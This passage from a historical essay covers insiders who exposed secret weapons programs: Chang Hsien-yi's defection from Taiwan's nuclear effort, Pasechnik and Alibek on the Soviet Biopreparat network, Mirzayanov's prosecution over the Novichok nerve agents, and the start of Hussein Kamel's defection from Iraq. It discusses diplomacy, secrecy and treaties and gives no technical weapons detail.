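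Accounts differ on how quickly Taiwan gave in. The Taipei Times (2017) reports that the laboratory was shut within days of Chang's arrival in the United States, and the BBC reports that the program was over within a month. On 24 March 1988, the Los Angeles Times cited a New York Times report that Taiwan had stopped building the plant and shut down the reactor. State Department papers in the National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014) include one from that week on decommissioning the reactor and several from May and June on shipping its heavy water, a coolant, to the United States.

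Lee's government probably conceded within weeks and spent the rest of the year on the physical work. Workers filled the unfinished plant with concrete from 50 trucks, most of the island's output for that day. Farley writes that by late 1988 American officials had no significant worries left. Removing nearly all the used fuel took a few more years.

The program ended quickly because Taiwan depended on the United States. Taiwan had lost its UN seat in 1971 and formal relations with Washington in 1979, but it still relied on the Americans for its defence. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, by refusing, Taiwan could have lost the enriched uranium that ran its power stations, imports that its defence and civilian industries needed, and the backing of its closest ally against China. Taiwan gave up the program even though Washington offered no solution to the threat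 from China that had prompted it.

Farley points out that the Americans also made it easy for Taiwan to give in. They kept the matter out of international forums and tried to spare Taiwan a public confession. Taiwan went on denying that it had ever planned to make nuclear weapons.

But Washington had most of this leverage in 1976 too, and Taiwan broke the promise it made then. By 1988 Washington also had a witness and was dealing with a new Taiwanese president. It is hard to say how much each contributed, though the witness was the one thing Taiwan could not explain away. Washington also had to be willing to use its leverage, and it had chosen not to with Israel, another ally.

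### Patriot or traitor

Taiwan's military listed Chang as a fugitive, and the authorities pursued him until the arrest warrant expired in July 2000, twelve and a half years later. He has never returned to Taiwan. The family moved from the safe house in Virginia to Idaho in 1990, and he worked at a government laboratory there until he retired in 2013. His memoir, based on interviews with the Taiwanese historian Chen Yi-shen, came out in December 2016 and revived the debate about him.

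Many in Taiwan still call Chang Hsien-yi a traitor, including some outside the party that ran the program. Wang Ting-yu of the Democratic Progressive Party, which officially opposes nuclear weapons, told the BBC that betraying one's country cannot be forgiven. Chang Jung-feng, who had served on Lee Teng-hui's national security team, said the defection had left the armed forces without a significant deterrent (Taipei Times, 2017). A columnist in the Taipei Times (2021) counted the defection among the reasons Taiwan has no nuclear deterrent in its present crisis with China.

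Whether Taiwan is worse off depends on what China would have done. Alexander Huang, a professor of strategic studies, told Cheung that the weapons would have been a useful bargaining tool with Beijing. Albright replied that they would have made a Chinese attack more likely and might have led Washington to cut its military aid. Deng's warning supports Albright, since a program that took years to finish would have given China time to carry out the threat. Farley thinks a Taiwanese bomb would have badly hurt efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but he accepts that it might have lowered the overall chance of war. He also notes that ending the program left Taiwan dependent on Washington for its security.

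Critics also object that Chang decided such a question alone. He did, but Taiwan was under one-party rule for nearly all of the program, and its citizens had never been asked. Chang has said he feared "ambitious politicians" would use the weapons. He also claims that generals loyal to Chiang Kai-shek's widow had set up their own chain of command to speed up the work, but this rests on his word. His account of his motives has also shifted. In 1988 he gave the Democratic Progressive Party as one of five reasons for resigning, and in 2017 he said he was surprised he had singled out the party.

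The plant also violated Taiwan's commitments to the United States, which makes the case for secrecy weaker than it was in Israel. Albright and Stricker want Taiwan's government to withdraw the label of traitor and recognise Chang's heroism. The presidential office and the defence ministry declined to comment when Cheung asked about Chang.

### Biopreparat and the director who left it

The Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty it had helped to create. It had signed the convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that held its official texts. Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Soviet leaders decided at about the same time to build a new biological weapons program around genetic engineering. Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories set up from the mid-1970s under the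 pretence of developing civilian biotechnology, did much of the work.

Christopher Davis, who served on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff from 1987 to 1996, estimates that Biopreparat had some 50 establishments. Some were fronts that did ordinary commercial or medical work, and others made the network's machines and chemicals so it did not have to rely on outside suppliers. In Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, an interview from the late 1990s, he put its workforce at tens of thousands over 25 years. By then, far fewer remained, and some had gone six months without pay. The workforce figure covers only the civilian side, since the Defence Ministry ran its own institutes with separate staff.

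Pasechnik ran one of the leading institutes, in Leningrad. In late October 1989, on an official trip to France, he contacted the British embassy in Paris, and the British brought him to the United Kingdom. Intelligence officers questioned him for months. The British kept his defection quiet and shared his information privately with the Americans.

Pasechnik lived in Britain until he died of a stroke in 2001. Much less is public about his family. Davis, who helped debrief him, described the Soviet laboratories to Frontline at length but did not mention Pasechnik's relatives or how he got out of France. Chang's wife and children were in Japan before he boarded his own flight, so Taiwan could not hold them. Pasechnik's relatives may not have been as well protected.

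### What the British knew before and after

British analysts already believed that the Soviet Union was cheating before Pasechnik defected. In 1979 an anthrax epidemic had broken out in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Davis recalls that by the mid-to-late 1980s his colleagues firmly believed in a substantial secret program. But academic experts were sceptical, and Western intelligence staffs were heavily criticized for their suspicions. Davis also admits that his colleagues had "quite a lot of the bones" of the program but little detail about the weapons.

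They had also been arguing about whether the program was tactical, meant to supply weapons for the battlefield, or strategic, meant to threaten whole populations and perhaps decide a war. Davis says his heart sank when his superior handed him the first message about Pasechnik's information, because he saw at once that at least a large part of the program was strategic. Months of questioning then revealed a large, expensive network that had operated across the country without interruption since the early 1970s.

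Pasechnik changed what officials believed about the program's size and purpose more than whether they believed it existed. He also made it possible to act. Davis stresses that a government has to be very sure before it makes such an accusation openly, and his service could not substantiate its claims until the autumn of 1989. Pasechnik's account still calls for some caution, because he was a single witness describing a large system, most of which he could not have seen himself. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions. They learned part of what they knew about the military side from military scientists who talked while working or relaxing with them.

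### Private protests, rehearsed denials

Soviet officials had worked out what they could lose well before anyone complained. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) contains translations of internal Soviet papers collected by Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official. Outsiders can use them to follow the cover-up almost week by week.

By 19 December 1989, less than two months after Pasechnik left, senior officials had discussed Sverdlovsk and decided to keep to the story of natural causes. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry circulated a draft to 15 people suggesting that the government could say it was investigating the accident and exchange some information with the Americans. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected on 10 January that any exchange would contradict the official position that the Soviet Union had never had biological weapons. The Foreign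 Ministry dropped the wording the next day. Katayev and a colleague complained that the deputy minister responsible had no right to disclose such information, although he had disclosed it only to other Soviet officials.

The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990, more than six months after Pasechnik's arrival. They said they had information about a large secret program. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw military industry as a member of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, wrote an account of the program for the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had asked for one. Hoffman finds the account so selective that he thinks officials were deceiving Gorbachev. How much Gorbachev had known until then is unclear.

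The Americans kept raising the matter in private. Two days after Zaikov's letter, Secretary of State James Baker handed Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze a paper on the program during a limousine ride to a monastery outside Moscow. Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be true but would check. In fact, he had known about the concealment and discussed it. President Bush raised the program with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June, and Baker supplied another paper in July. At the end of that month, officials met twice in Zaikov's office to write Shevardnadze's answer. On 1 August Shevardnadze told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." In his memoirs he alluded to the episode and added that lying is always unproductive.

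The lie had few consequences for Moscow at the time. Bush had not mentioned biological weapons when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, a few weeks after Pasechnik's defection, because Germany's future and Gorbachev's weakening hold on power were more pressing. Davis says the leaders of both Western governments chose to offer the Soviets a way out and not attack them in public. This made sense because a public quarrel might have strengthened Gorbachev's opponents. But Soviet officials who refused risked only another confidential paper, whereas in Taiwan, where the same approach had worked, refusal would have been ruinous.

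### The visits of 1991

The talks led to a visit in January 1991, when a small British and American team spent two weeks at four Biopreparat sites: one in Leningrad, two south of Moscow and one near Novosibirsk in Siberia. Pasechnik's information gave the team a great advantage, because they knew roughly what each building was for and their hosts were aware of this. But Moscow had had 15 months since his defection to prepare.

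Davis describes "clean and sparkling" laboratories where the hosts had a civilian or defensive explanation for everything. They used up the time with long speeches, banned video and insisted on taking any photographs themselves. At one site the visitors entered a dark steel test chamber, and the Russians said the bulb had burned out or the switch was broken. When a colleague passed Davis a pocket torch, a host seized Davis's hand and held on for several minutes, apparently fearing that the torch was a secret sampling device. Asked about dents in the chamber's door, the Russians said a workman had hammered it to make it fit. At the Siberian site, a question about smallpox stopped the tour for about an hour while the staff made telephone calls.

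The team came home more suspicious than before but without an admission. Pasechnik's information strengthened their evidence, since without it an outsider could have thought the same equipment was for vaccine research. They still had to infer a room's purpose from its construction, and the Soviet government could continue to offer its own explanation.

### Alibek, Yeltsin and the institutes that stayed shut

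A Soviet delegation made the return visit in December 1991 and toured the remains of the American program, which President Nixon had ended in 1969. The Americans answered every question they could, and Davis heard details that even people in the United States and Britain had not known. He thinks the tour convinced some of the visitors but left others determined to report that the program could restart within months.

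Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he was one of the visitors it convinced. He resigned, moved to the United States in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek. He supported Pasechnik's description of the program, which he had known from a higher position, and years later he told his story in public. His account gave outsiders an important check on Pasechnik's, because two senior people who had left separately, for different countries, described the same program.

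In early 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russian state, stopped in Britain on his way to the United States and told the British that the biological weapons program was still going on. Davis believes Yeltsin felt deceived by Gorbachev's government. Yeltsin said he wanted to dismiss the program's chiefs, close the establishments and move the scientists to useful work. Later that year he publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the convention, and he ordered the program to stop.

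The sequence of events suggests that Pasechnik played only a limited role in Yeltsin's confession. The Soviet government had known of his evidence for more than a year and a half through diplomatic protests, and it kept denying the program until the Soviet Union collapsed. Yeltsin could blame the old regime, which made confession far easier for him than for Gorbachev. Pasechnik probably ensured that foreign governments that already knew much about the program asked Yeltsin about it in his first weeks in office.

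Years after the confession, Davis found several of the old chiefs, including the general who ran Biopreparat, in much the same positions, and he believed that some offensive work continued. Zilinskas reports that after Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials went back to claiming that the Soviet program had been purely defensive. The Defence Ministry's biological institutes were still closed to outsiders when he wrote in 2016.

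### Why both men got out

Taiwan and the Soviet Union both disguised weapons work as civilian science, which gave their scientists reasons to travel. Taiwan sent Chang to study in Tennessee, where the CIA first noticed him. The Soviet government let Pasechnik go to France as the director of a supposedly civilian laboratory. A state can close this escape route by forbidding all such travel, but it then loses foreign training and equipment, and its cover story becomes harder to believe.

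Both men then needed a government willing to take them in. The CIA had known Chang for years, had tested his honesty and could supply a passport. Pasechnik seems to have had no such preparation, and his safety depended on how the British responded when he contacted them. Fortunately for him, British analysts already suspected the program and could judge what he said. Vanunu had the backing of a newspaper but no government, and Israeli agents abducted him in Rome.

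Secrecy gave the two men only limited protection. Soviet officials knew that Pasechnik had gone and guessed what he was saying. Taiwan's defence minister disclosed the warrant for Chang in March 1988, and within days the press had named Chang as Washington's source. Only their addresses stayed secret. The Americans put Chang's family in a safe house because they feared that Taiwanese agents or patriotic extremists would kill him. They had reason to worry, because in 1984 gangsters working for Taiwan's military intelligence had murdered the writer Henry Liu at his home in California. That killing had badly damaged relations with Washington, and Taiwan needed the alliance, so its government had good reason not to try again.

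Chang paid a price even so. He told the BBC that his only regret was not seeing his parents before they died.

Safe exits are also the ones outsiders hear about. A scientist whom the security services stopped at the airport, or who asked an embassy for help and got none, may have left no public trace. The Soviet case hints that this unseen group could be large. Zilinskas writes that all insider information about the program came from its civilian side. The officers who ran the military institutes have either kept silent or denied that the program was offensive.

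## Vil Mirzayanov's prosecution over Soviet nerve agents, from 1992

Unlike Chang and Pasechnik, who told foreign governments what they knew and left home for good, Vil Mirzayanov went to the newspapers and stayed. He was a chemist who had spent 27 years at a secret weapons institute in Moscow. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, wrote that the institute had developed a nerve agent more powerful than any known before, while the Kremlin was assuring other governments that it had stopped producing chemical weapons. The Russian state jailed Mirzayanov twice, tried him behind closed doors and then dropped the case in March 1994. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not list the poisons he exposed, now known as Novichok agents, until 2020.

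### A chemist who guarded the institute's secrets

Mirzayanov joined the State Research Institute of Organic Chemistry and Technology in 1965. According to the Iofe Center's *Mirzayanov Vil Sultanovich*, a biography in a Russian archive, he rose to head its department for countering foreign technical intelligence, which had to keep other countries from learning what the institute made. Proekt's *The Secret Folio* (2018), a Russian investigation that drew on his case files, reports that he checked the air the institute released after its tests. He did not design the nerve agents. His two duties were probably connected, since foreign spies could have learned a good deal from traces in the air.

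Mirzayanov first complained inside the institute, and his superiors rebuffed him, according to Outskirts Press' *Biography of Dr. Vil Mirzayanov*. In 1991 he hinted at the program in a short article for Kuranty, a Moscow newspaper. Nobody in the West reacted, but his superiors did, his wife Nuria said in the Los Angeles Times' *Jailed Russian Chemist Is Free-Speech Hero* (1992), and he was one of the first to be dismissed when the institute cut its staff in February 1992. He wrote the article that made him famous after he lost his job.

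### An article timed to the treaty

Negotiators in Geneva finished drafting the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992, and Russia was due to sign it the following January. Mirzayanov believed the people who ran the program wanted to keep the new weapon secret to avoid having to declare and destroy it under the treaty.

One of those people was General Anatoly Kuntsevich, a former head of the Soviet chemical weapons program who now chaired President Yeltsin's committee on chemical disarmament. He was asking Western governments for hundreds of millions of dollars to pay for disarmament. Mirzayanov told Moscow News in May 1993 that the generals would spend some of the money on new weapons, according to *Post-Soviet Sakharovs*, an article from the time by Waller, a Washington policy analyst. Mirzayanov only suspected this, but the suspicion was natural given Kuntsevich's two roles.

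Mirzayanov gave several compatible accounts of his motives. On the day of his arrest he told his interrogators that hiding the new poisons harmed Russia and benefited only the heads of the military chemical industry. He later told the American writer David Wise, "It occurred to me that I was engaged in a criminal enterprise."

His co-author, Fedorov, came from outside the program. He worked at the Academy of Sciences, studied chemical pollution and had never signed a secrecy pledge. The two men published "Poisoned Politics" in the weekly Moscow News on 20 September. Just before it came out, they visited Will Englund, the Baltimore Sun's Moscow correspondent, hoping that a story in the West would give them some protection, Englund recalled in the NZ Herald in 2018. Western experts Englund consulted that day doubted the claim. Over the next month he found other scientists from the institute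 and wrote a fuller article, which identified the agent as Novichok, Russian for "newcomer".

According to the Moscow News article, the institute had made an agent significantly more effective than VX, until then the deadliest nerve agent. It had used the agent in binary weapons, in which two less harmful substances mix after launch. Field tests in Uzbekistan had ended in early 1992. On 29 January that year, Yeltsin had promised to observe a 1990 agreement with the United States to stop producing chemical weapons.

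Later evidence supports the claim about the agent better than the claim about the binary weapon. In *Chemical Weapons in Russia*, Fedorov (1994) wrote that he and Mirzayanov had only inferred the binary weapon's existence from official statements. Vladimir Uglev, a chemist who had made some of the agents, told Proekt that the binary version never worked and that the generals had deceived the Soviet leadership to win a Lenin Prize for it. Estimates of the quantity range from Uglev's 200 kilograms to Mirzayanov's ten tonnes. Mirzayanov had headed a department in the institute but could not see the whole program.

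The work also probably broke no treaty. Neither country had ratified the 1990 agreement, and nobody had yet signed the convention, as a Foreign Ministry official pointed out after the arrest. Kuntsevich told Englund, "We played the game under the agreed-upon rules." Waller counters that a 1989 accord required Moscow to give Washington detailed lists of the compounds it was developing, and that Moscow had not done so by December 1993. Russia's case for secrecy was therefore weaker than Israel's, because Russia had publicly promised to stop, but stronger than the case for keeping the Soviet biological program secret.

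### The arrest and a secret law

On the morning of 22 October 1992, about 15 men came to Mirzayanov's flat. Most were from the Security Ministry, which had taken over the KGB's domestic work. They took him to Lefortovo, the old KGB prison, where he could not see his wife or a lawyer for at least ten days. Agents also searched Fedorov's home, confiscated two copies of the newspaper containing his article, and held him for a day, according to The Moscow Times' *Scientists Arrested For Article*. On 30 October the ministry charged Mirzayanov with disclosing state secrets.

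Mirzayanov went home after 11 or 12 days, on a promise not to leave. Waller credits a group of reformers in the parliament with securing his release. His family then lived on small grants from human rights groups while the investigation went on for more than a year.

The complaint against Mirzayanov had come from the institute. Fedorov blamed its director, Viktor Petrunin, who shared the Lenin Prize for the binary weapon. The institute's representative later told a court that the deputy director had written to the Security Ministry, following a still-secret instruction.

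Investigators also pressured journalists. In April 1993 they called Englund to Lefortovo on two successive days and asked him to name his informants, as The Christian Science Monitor's *US Reporter Called For Questioning By Russia's KGB* reported at the time. He refused. Agents later demanded notes and tapes from Moscow News and another magazine.

Prosecutors charged Mirzayanov under Article 75 of the criminal code, which punished people who disclosed state secrets that their employer had entrusted to them. Fedorov had no such secrets, so prosecutors could use him only as a witness. Reports at the time gave the maximum sentence under Article 75 as either five or eight years. Russia had not yet written its own definition of a state secret. Yeltsin had signed a decree in January 1992 that kept the Soviet rules, which the government had never published.

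Those rules apparently did not mention chemical weapons. In an article reprinted in *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas*, a statement to the US Senate by Moynihan (1994), Wise suggested that the government had left them out to avoid advertising that it had any. On 30 March 1993, five months after the arrest, Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed an order adding them. The order was marked "Top Secret", and Mirzayanov found it only when he was preparing his defence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Whistle-Blower Calls Closed Trial 'a Crime'*. Englund recalled that the details of the charge were secret and that Mirzayanov was not allowed to know them. If so, he must have seen part of the file later, since he obtained the order.

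A month after Chernomyrdin signed the order, the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Kolesnikov, wrote to the investigators. In Proekt's translation, he complained that Mirzayanov had revealed details that Russia would not give other countries in its future declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it had signed three months earlier. If the translation is accurate, the letter is better evidence than anything Mirzayanov published that the army meant to withhold information from those declarations.

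The prosecution's own evidence, which was not public, supported the article. The newspaper Trud pointed out within a week that the arrest had also publicly lent the article credibility. JPRS's *Arms Control* (1992) lists a translation of Trud's report.

### Tried in private, freed in public

The trial began in Moscow on 6 January 1994, six days before President Clinton was due in the city. The State Department had asked several times for international observers, but the judges let no one in. They adjourned after half an hour because a judge and Mirzayanov's lawyer were ill, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Trial of Scientist Raises Doubts About Russian Freedoms*.

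On 12 December 1993, Russian voters approved a new constitution that forbade courts to apply unpublished laws. When the trial resumed on 24 January 1994, Mirzayanov's lawyer argued that this ruled out the whole case, and that Chernomyrdin's order could not criminalize something done six months before it was issued. The three judges rejected every motion. Mirzayanov said he would take no further part in a trial he considered unconstitutional, and on 27 January police arrested him for failing to attend.

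The police first put Mirzayanov in a 15-square-metre cell with about 50 other prisoners, according to Clarke's *Secret trial of Russian scientist* (1994). As attention grew, the prison moved him to a cell with one other man. On 3 February the prosecutor postponed the hearing and blamed the journalists and human rights activists waiting in the corridor for a glimpse of the prisoner. The Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Trial Halted Over Calm Reporters' 'Circus-Like' Behavior* described them as standing quietly behind a line of armed troops.

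The prosecutor's office then asked for the case back, and the court returned it. Higgins (1994) reported in *Whistle-blower emerges from jail in Moscow* that on 22 February the prison warden summoned Mirzayanov, gave him 50 roubles for the Metro and advised him not to come back. On 11 March the acting prosecutor general, Alexei Ilyushenko, closed the case on the ground that Mirzayanov had committed no crime. Mirzayanov had spent about 40 days in jail.

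Mirzayanov sued, and in June 1994 a Moscow district court awarded him 30 million roubles (about $15,500), with two-thirds to be paid by the prosecutor's office and the rest by the institute. The judge rejected his claim against the security service, whose lawyer argued that it was not responsible for the acts of the ministry it had replaced. The Moscow Times' *Landmark Court Case Won by Mirzayanov* reported that this was thought to be the first successful suit of its kind against the prosecutor's office in Russian or Soviet history.

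The award lasted about a month. The Moscow city court set it aside and sent the claim back for further investigation, partly because Russian law did not provide compensation for emotional harm, according to The Moscow Times' *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov*. Andrei Mironov, a former political prisoner who had interpreted for Englund at Lefortovo, thought the judges feared a flood of similar claims. Mirzayanov went into opposition politics for a time and emigrated to the United States in 1996.

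### Why the prosecution collapsed

Wise thought Western pressure largely explained the outcome, and Englund remembered both the United States and Germany pressing Moscow. The American ambassador, Thomas Pickering, said publicly that it seemed strange to prosecute someone for telling the truth about work that was contrary to a treaty obligation. He was overstating the obligation, since Russia had signed the treaty but not ratified it. A week before the case closed, Foreign Minister Andrei Kozyrev said that Yeltsin wanted it over, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Arms Whistle-Blower Cleared*.

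American protests had little effect for months, although Yeltsin needed Western support in his 1993 struggle with the parliament and American money to destroy the chemical stockpile. The Americans protested again on the eve of Clinton's visit, but within two weeks of the summit Mirzayanov was back in prison. Washington did not put its aid at risk. At the summit it signed two accords on chemical disarmament, one of which allotted money to Russia. Waller had urged it to make such funding conditional on the scientists' rights.

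Mirzayanov attributed the delay to the weakness of Yeltsin's government, which he said could not control the military and its industries and could not have stopped the trial if it had wanted to. This may be too generous to Yeltsin, who said nothing in public during the trial, but it is consistent with how different parts of the state disagreed over the case. The judges were willing to continue, while the prosecutor general, Alexei Kazannik, seemed eager to be rid of it. Kazannik resigned on 26 February in a dispute over an amnesty for Yeltsin's enemies. Yeltsin dismissed the head of the security service two days later, according to The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Fires Aide as Rebels Walk Free*. Kazannik's successor closed the case, so the decision probably did not depend on Kazannik.

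Russian newspapers kept the case in public view. They could report the arrest, print the defence's arguments and mock the charge, which no Soviet newspaper could have done ten years earlier. "I'm lucky. There is a lot of publicity," Mirzayanov said after his release. Vanunu's case also attracted publicity, and Nobel Prize winners signed petitions for him, but he served his full 18-year sentence. Israel's main ally did not want to discuss the weapons he had exposed, whereas governments newly friendly with Russia were asking about Mirzayanov's trial. This suggests that the interest of foreign governments mattered more than petitions.

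The legal case against Mirzayanov was weak. He had published no formulas, and he said he had never had access to technical information about making the agents. Fedorov argued that the new agent and the test site had both appeared in print before their article. He added that the constitution in force before December 1993 had also required the state to publish its secrecy rules. Fedorov was not neutral, but the government's conduct supports him, because it would not have needed Chernomyrdin's order if the existing list had covered the article.

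However, all these weaknesses already existed in October 1992, and they did not stop the investigation or persuade the judges. They did give the prosecutor a respectable reason to end the case, because he could find that no crime had taken place without anyone admitting that foreigners had influenced the decision. Englund thought the government also got the excuse it was looking for when Mironov, during the trial, declared the record of Englund's interrogation inaccurate. Englund had refused to sign that record, and Mironov had signed it as interpreter.

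Foreign pressure was probably the main reason the government wanted the case to end, and the flimsy charge made it easy to end. Both depended on the unusual conditions of 1994, when Russia's president needed Western help and the security service could harass the press but not silence it. The scientists whom Russia tried for treason in the 2020s had much less protection.

### Two councillors from the Volga

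Two other men from the program spoke out in support of Mirzayanov but attracted less attention abroad than he did. Both came from Shikhany, a closed military town near the Volga where the institute had a branch. They sat on the council of the nearby city of Volsk and, as elected officials, had immunity from prosecution.

Vladimir Uglev knew more about the nerve agents than Mirzayanov did, since he had made some of them. He came forward in early 1993, after Russia had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, and described 15 years of work on hundreds of compounds. His employers dismissed him, and the Security Ministry opened a criminal investigation. That October, he told Waller he expected to stand trial because there had been so little outcry abroad.

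According to Clarke, Uglev accused the authorities of destroying old weapons at Shikhany cheaply and dangerously, and threatened to publish the new agent's formula unless they replied by 4 February 1994. Mirzayanov never made such a threat. Publication would have let anyone with a laboratory make the weapon. It would also have destroyed the defence that served Mirzayanov best, that he had revealed the program without revealing how to copy it. Yet Uglev worried that corrupt officers would sell the agents abroad, and he wanted the government to declare them and place them under international control. In 2018 he was still speaking freely to reporters.

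In 1982, Vladimir Petrenko, a 23-year-old army lieutenant, volunteered for what he understood to be a test of protective equipment at Shikhany. He said that staff had him breathe a toxic substance through the window of a chamber, and that he then developed serious diseases of the lungs, liver and skin. He won his council seat on an environmental platform, and the army expelled him and withheld his pension.

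Petrenko spoke for Mirzayanov and Uglev at a Moscow conference in February 1993. Three days later, the heads of Petrenko's old laboratory called a meeting to ask the council to lift his immunity so that prosecutors could charge him. The organisers claimed a unanimous vote against him, while his supporters said that 800 of the 1,100 voters had backed him. Waller noticed that the military called Petrenko a fabricator while also accusing him of exposing secrets, which is hard to reconcile.

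Petrenko later sued for damage to his health and lost. The Supreme Court upheld the decision of a regional court, which had attributed his illnesses to earlier disease. Judges also pointed to his work on the Chernobyl clean-up in 1986. According to Waller, the army sent him there although doctors had found him unfit. The hearings were closed and the papers secret, but Proekt obtained the ruling, in which the court accepted that the experiment took place. In a statement in the file, a military doctor mentioned other volunteers and a control group, and recorded a change in Petrenko's blood of the kind that nerve agents cause.

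That is good evidence that the army exposed him to such an agent, but much weaker evidence that the agent made him ill. The judges relied on the doctor, who insisted that the dose was harmless and that the other volunteers had no complaints. The doctor may have wanted to defend his own part in the experiment. Uglev thinks the substance may have been a Novichok agent, but nobody has established which agent it was.

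Andrei Zheleznyakov, a chemist at the institute, was poisoned in a laboratory accident in 1987. His colleagues urged him to take the blame. He refused, but the institute gave him a disability pension on condition that he kept quiet. He spoke out in late 1992 to support Mirzayanov and Fedorov, and died in July 1993.

### Off the lists until 2020

The convention has lists, called schedules, of chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors routinely check. Negotiators left the Novichok agents off these lists. Mirzayanov argued that this was because Russia had kept the agents secret, according to Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia’s Novichok ‘conspiracy’*. The convention still bans any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, listed or not, so a Russian newspaper was wrong to conclude in March 1994 that the omission let Russia keep the weapon without breaking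 the treaty. The omission did mean, though, that inspectors had no routine reason to look for the agents.

Mirzayanov at first advised against ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention. By 1997 he had changed his mind, and he wrote to the American senator Richard Lugar that he had not understood how strict the inspections were, or that members could add new chemicals to the lists. In the letter, which the Federation of American Scientists published, he called the convention the most viable way to bring the program under control. The convention took effect on 29 April 1997 without Russia, as RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997) reported, and Russia adopted its ratification law that November.

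Members did not use their power to add the agents to the lists for more than twenty years. One early difficulty was that negotiators cannot list a chemical without knowing what it is, and Mirzayanov had published no formulas in 1992. Withholding them was responsible, but it left it to governments to obtain the formulas. Waller's article had proposed that they demand them from Russia. Uglev had said that he and his colleagues would meet any qualified Russian official, and Mirzayanov was living in New Jersey, where American officials could easily have asked him. In 2008 he published formulas in a book, *State Secrets*, but the agents stayed off the lists for more than a decade afterward, so missing information cannot explain the whole delay.

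Western governments may have preferred silence, since an official entry would have confirmed to other weapons programs that the published formulas were genuine. They also had a large, visible success to protect. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes of older chemical weapons, and the United States, Britain, Germany, Italy and Canada helped pay to destroy them. Russia finished the work on 27 September 2017, according to Luzin's *Russia and its chemical weapons*. When Proekt asked the OPCW a year later why the Novichok agents were not on the lists, its press office replied that the information was confidential.

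Uglev's fear of a leak came true well before that. In 1995 someone killed the Moscow banker Ivan Kivelidi with a poison on his telephone receiver. Prosecutors said that Leonid Rink, who ran a laboratory at Shikhany, had made it, and both Mirzayanov and Uglev thought it was probably a Novichok agent. A security officer later testified that his superiors told him in 1996 that they could not prosecute Rink for producing such a substance, because it was too new to be on Russia's list of poisons. Rink lost his clearance and his job for breaking secrecy rules.

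On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter were poisoned with a Novichok agent in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who was given a perfume bottle containing the agent, died that July. Britain blamed the Russian state. In November 2019, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add the Novichok agents to Schedule 1, its strictest list. The OPCW issued guidance on the change on 14 January 2020, according to SIPRI, and it took effect that June, almost 28 years after the Moscow News article.

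Listing the agents earlier would probably not have prevented the attack, because whoever ordered it was already willing to break the ban on using chemical weapons. But it would have obliged Russia to declare any stocks and where it had made them, or to lie about them in writing. In April 2018 Russia's ambassador to the OPCW denied that Moscow had ever worked on such a poison, although his government had prosecuted Mirzayanov in 1993 for revealing it.

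## Hussein Kamel's defection and killing, 1995 to 1996

Hussein Kamel, who had run all of Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan in August 1995. He was probably the most senior insider ever to leave a secret weapons program. Within two weeks Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and it gave UN inspectors more than half a million pages of documents. Iraqi officials feared what Kamel would say, and they did most of this before the inspectors had met him. Six months after he fled, he returned to Iraq with a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

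### Saddam's son-in-law

Kamel, a cousin of Saddam Hussein, was a second lieutenant in the palace guard when Saddam became president in 1979. He married Saddam's daughter Raghad in 1983, helped build up the Republican Guard, the regime's best troops, and took over the military industries during the war with Iran. By 1995 he was a general, the minister of industry and the head of the organisation that made Iraq's weapons. Cockburn (1996) reported in *Iraqi traitors fly home to death* that professional officers resented his rapid rise.

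He had also helped to keep Saddam in power by force. After the Gulf War he brutally suppressed the Kurds, according to Fedarko's *Dead on Arrival* (1996). The Independent's *Iraqi defector accused of mass murder* reported an unconfirmed account that he had used Scud missiles against rebel cities in 1991 over a senior colleague's objection.

Kamel's worst enemy was Saddam's eldest son, Uday. In *Turmoil in Iraq*, the University of Haifa historian Baram (1995) gives five possible reasons for the defection and puts the family feud first. The two men fought over money, power and prestige, and Uday had begun to take over Kamel's weapons repair business. On 7 August, according to a source Baram thought usually reliable, a family dinner near Tikrit ended in a violent argument, and one of Saddam's half-brothers was reportedly shot and wounded as he arrived home. Kamel left for Jordan that night.

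Baram warns against making too much of the feud, since Kamel had many bodyguards and direct access to Saddam, and had gained authority only weeks earlier. He may also have planned his exit before the dinner, because Bulgarian radio reported that Bulgarian officials expected his party on 10 August for talks about Iraq's debt. Pasechnik had also defected during an official trip abroad.

Iraq's intelligence service wrote its own explanation three weeks after the escape. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Report by the Director of Iraq's Intelligence Service* (1995), one of the Iraqi files that the United States obtained after the 2003 invasion, notes that Saddam had put Kamel's industries under the presidential auditors, and that the Special Security Department had begun to watch Kamel, his relatives and his contacts. Kamel had also stood for a place in the party leadership and lost. The intelligence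 service blamed King Hussein of Jordan, who it thought had persuaded Kamel that the Americans wanted him to replace Saddam.

The committee had some reason to suspect Washington, which had been trying to remove Saddam covertly and had seen a coup attempt fail that March. But the committee's report does not mention Uday, and officials writing for Saddam could hardly have blamed him. The audit and the surveillance are more useful evidence, because both would have frightened Hussein Kamel, who controlled a great deal of money. His successor at the weapons organisation later accused him of stealing $8.7 million from it.

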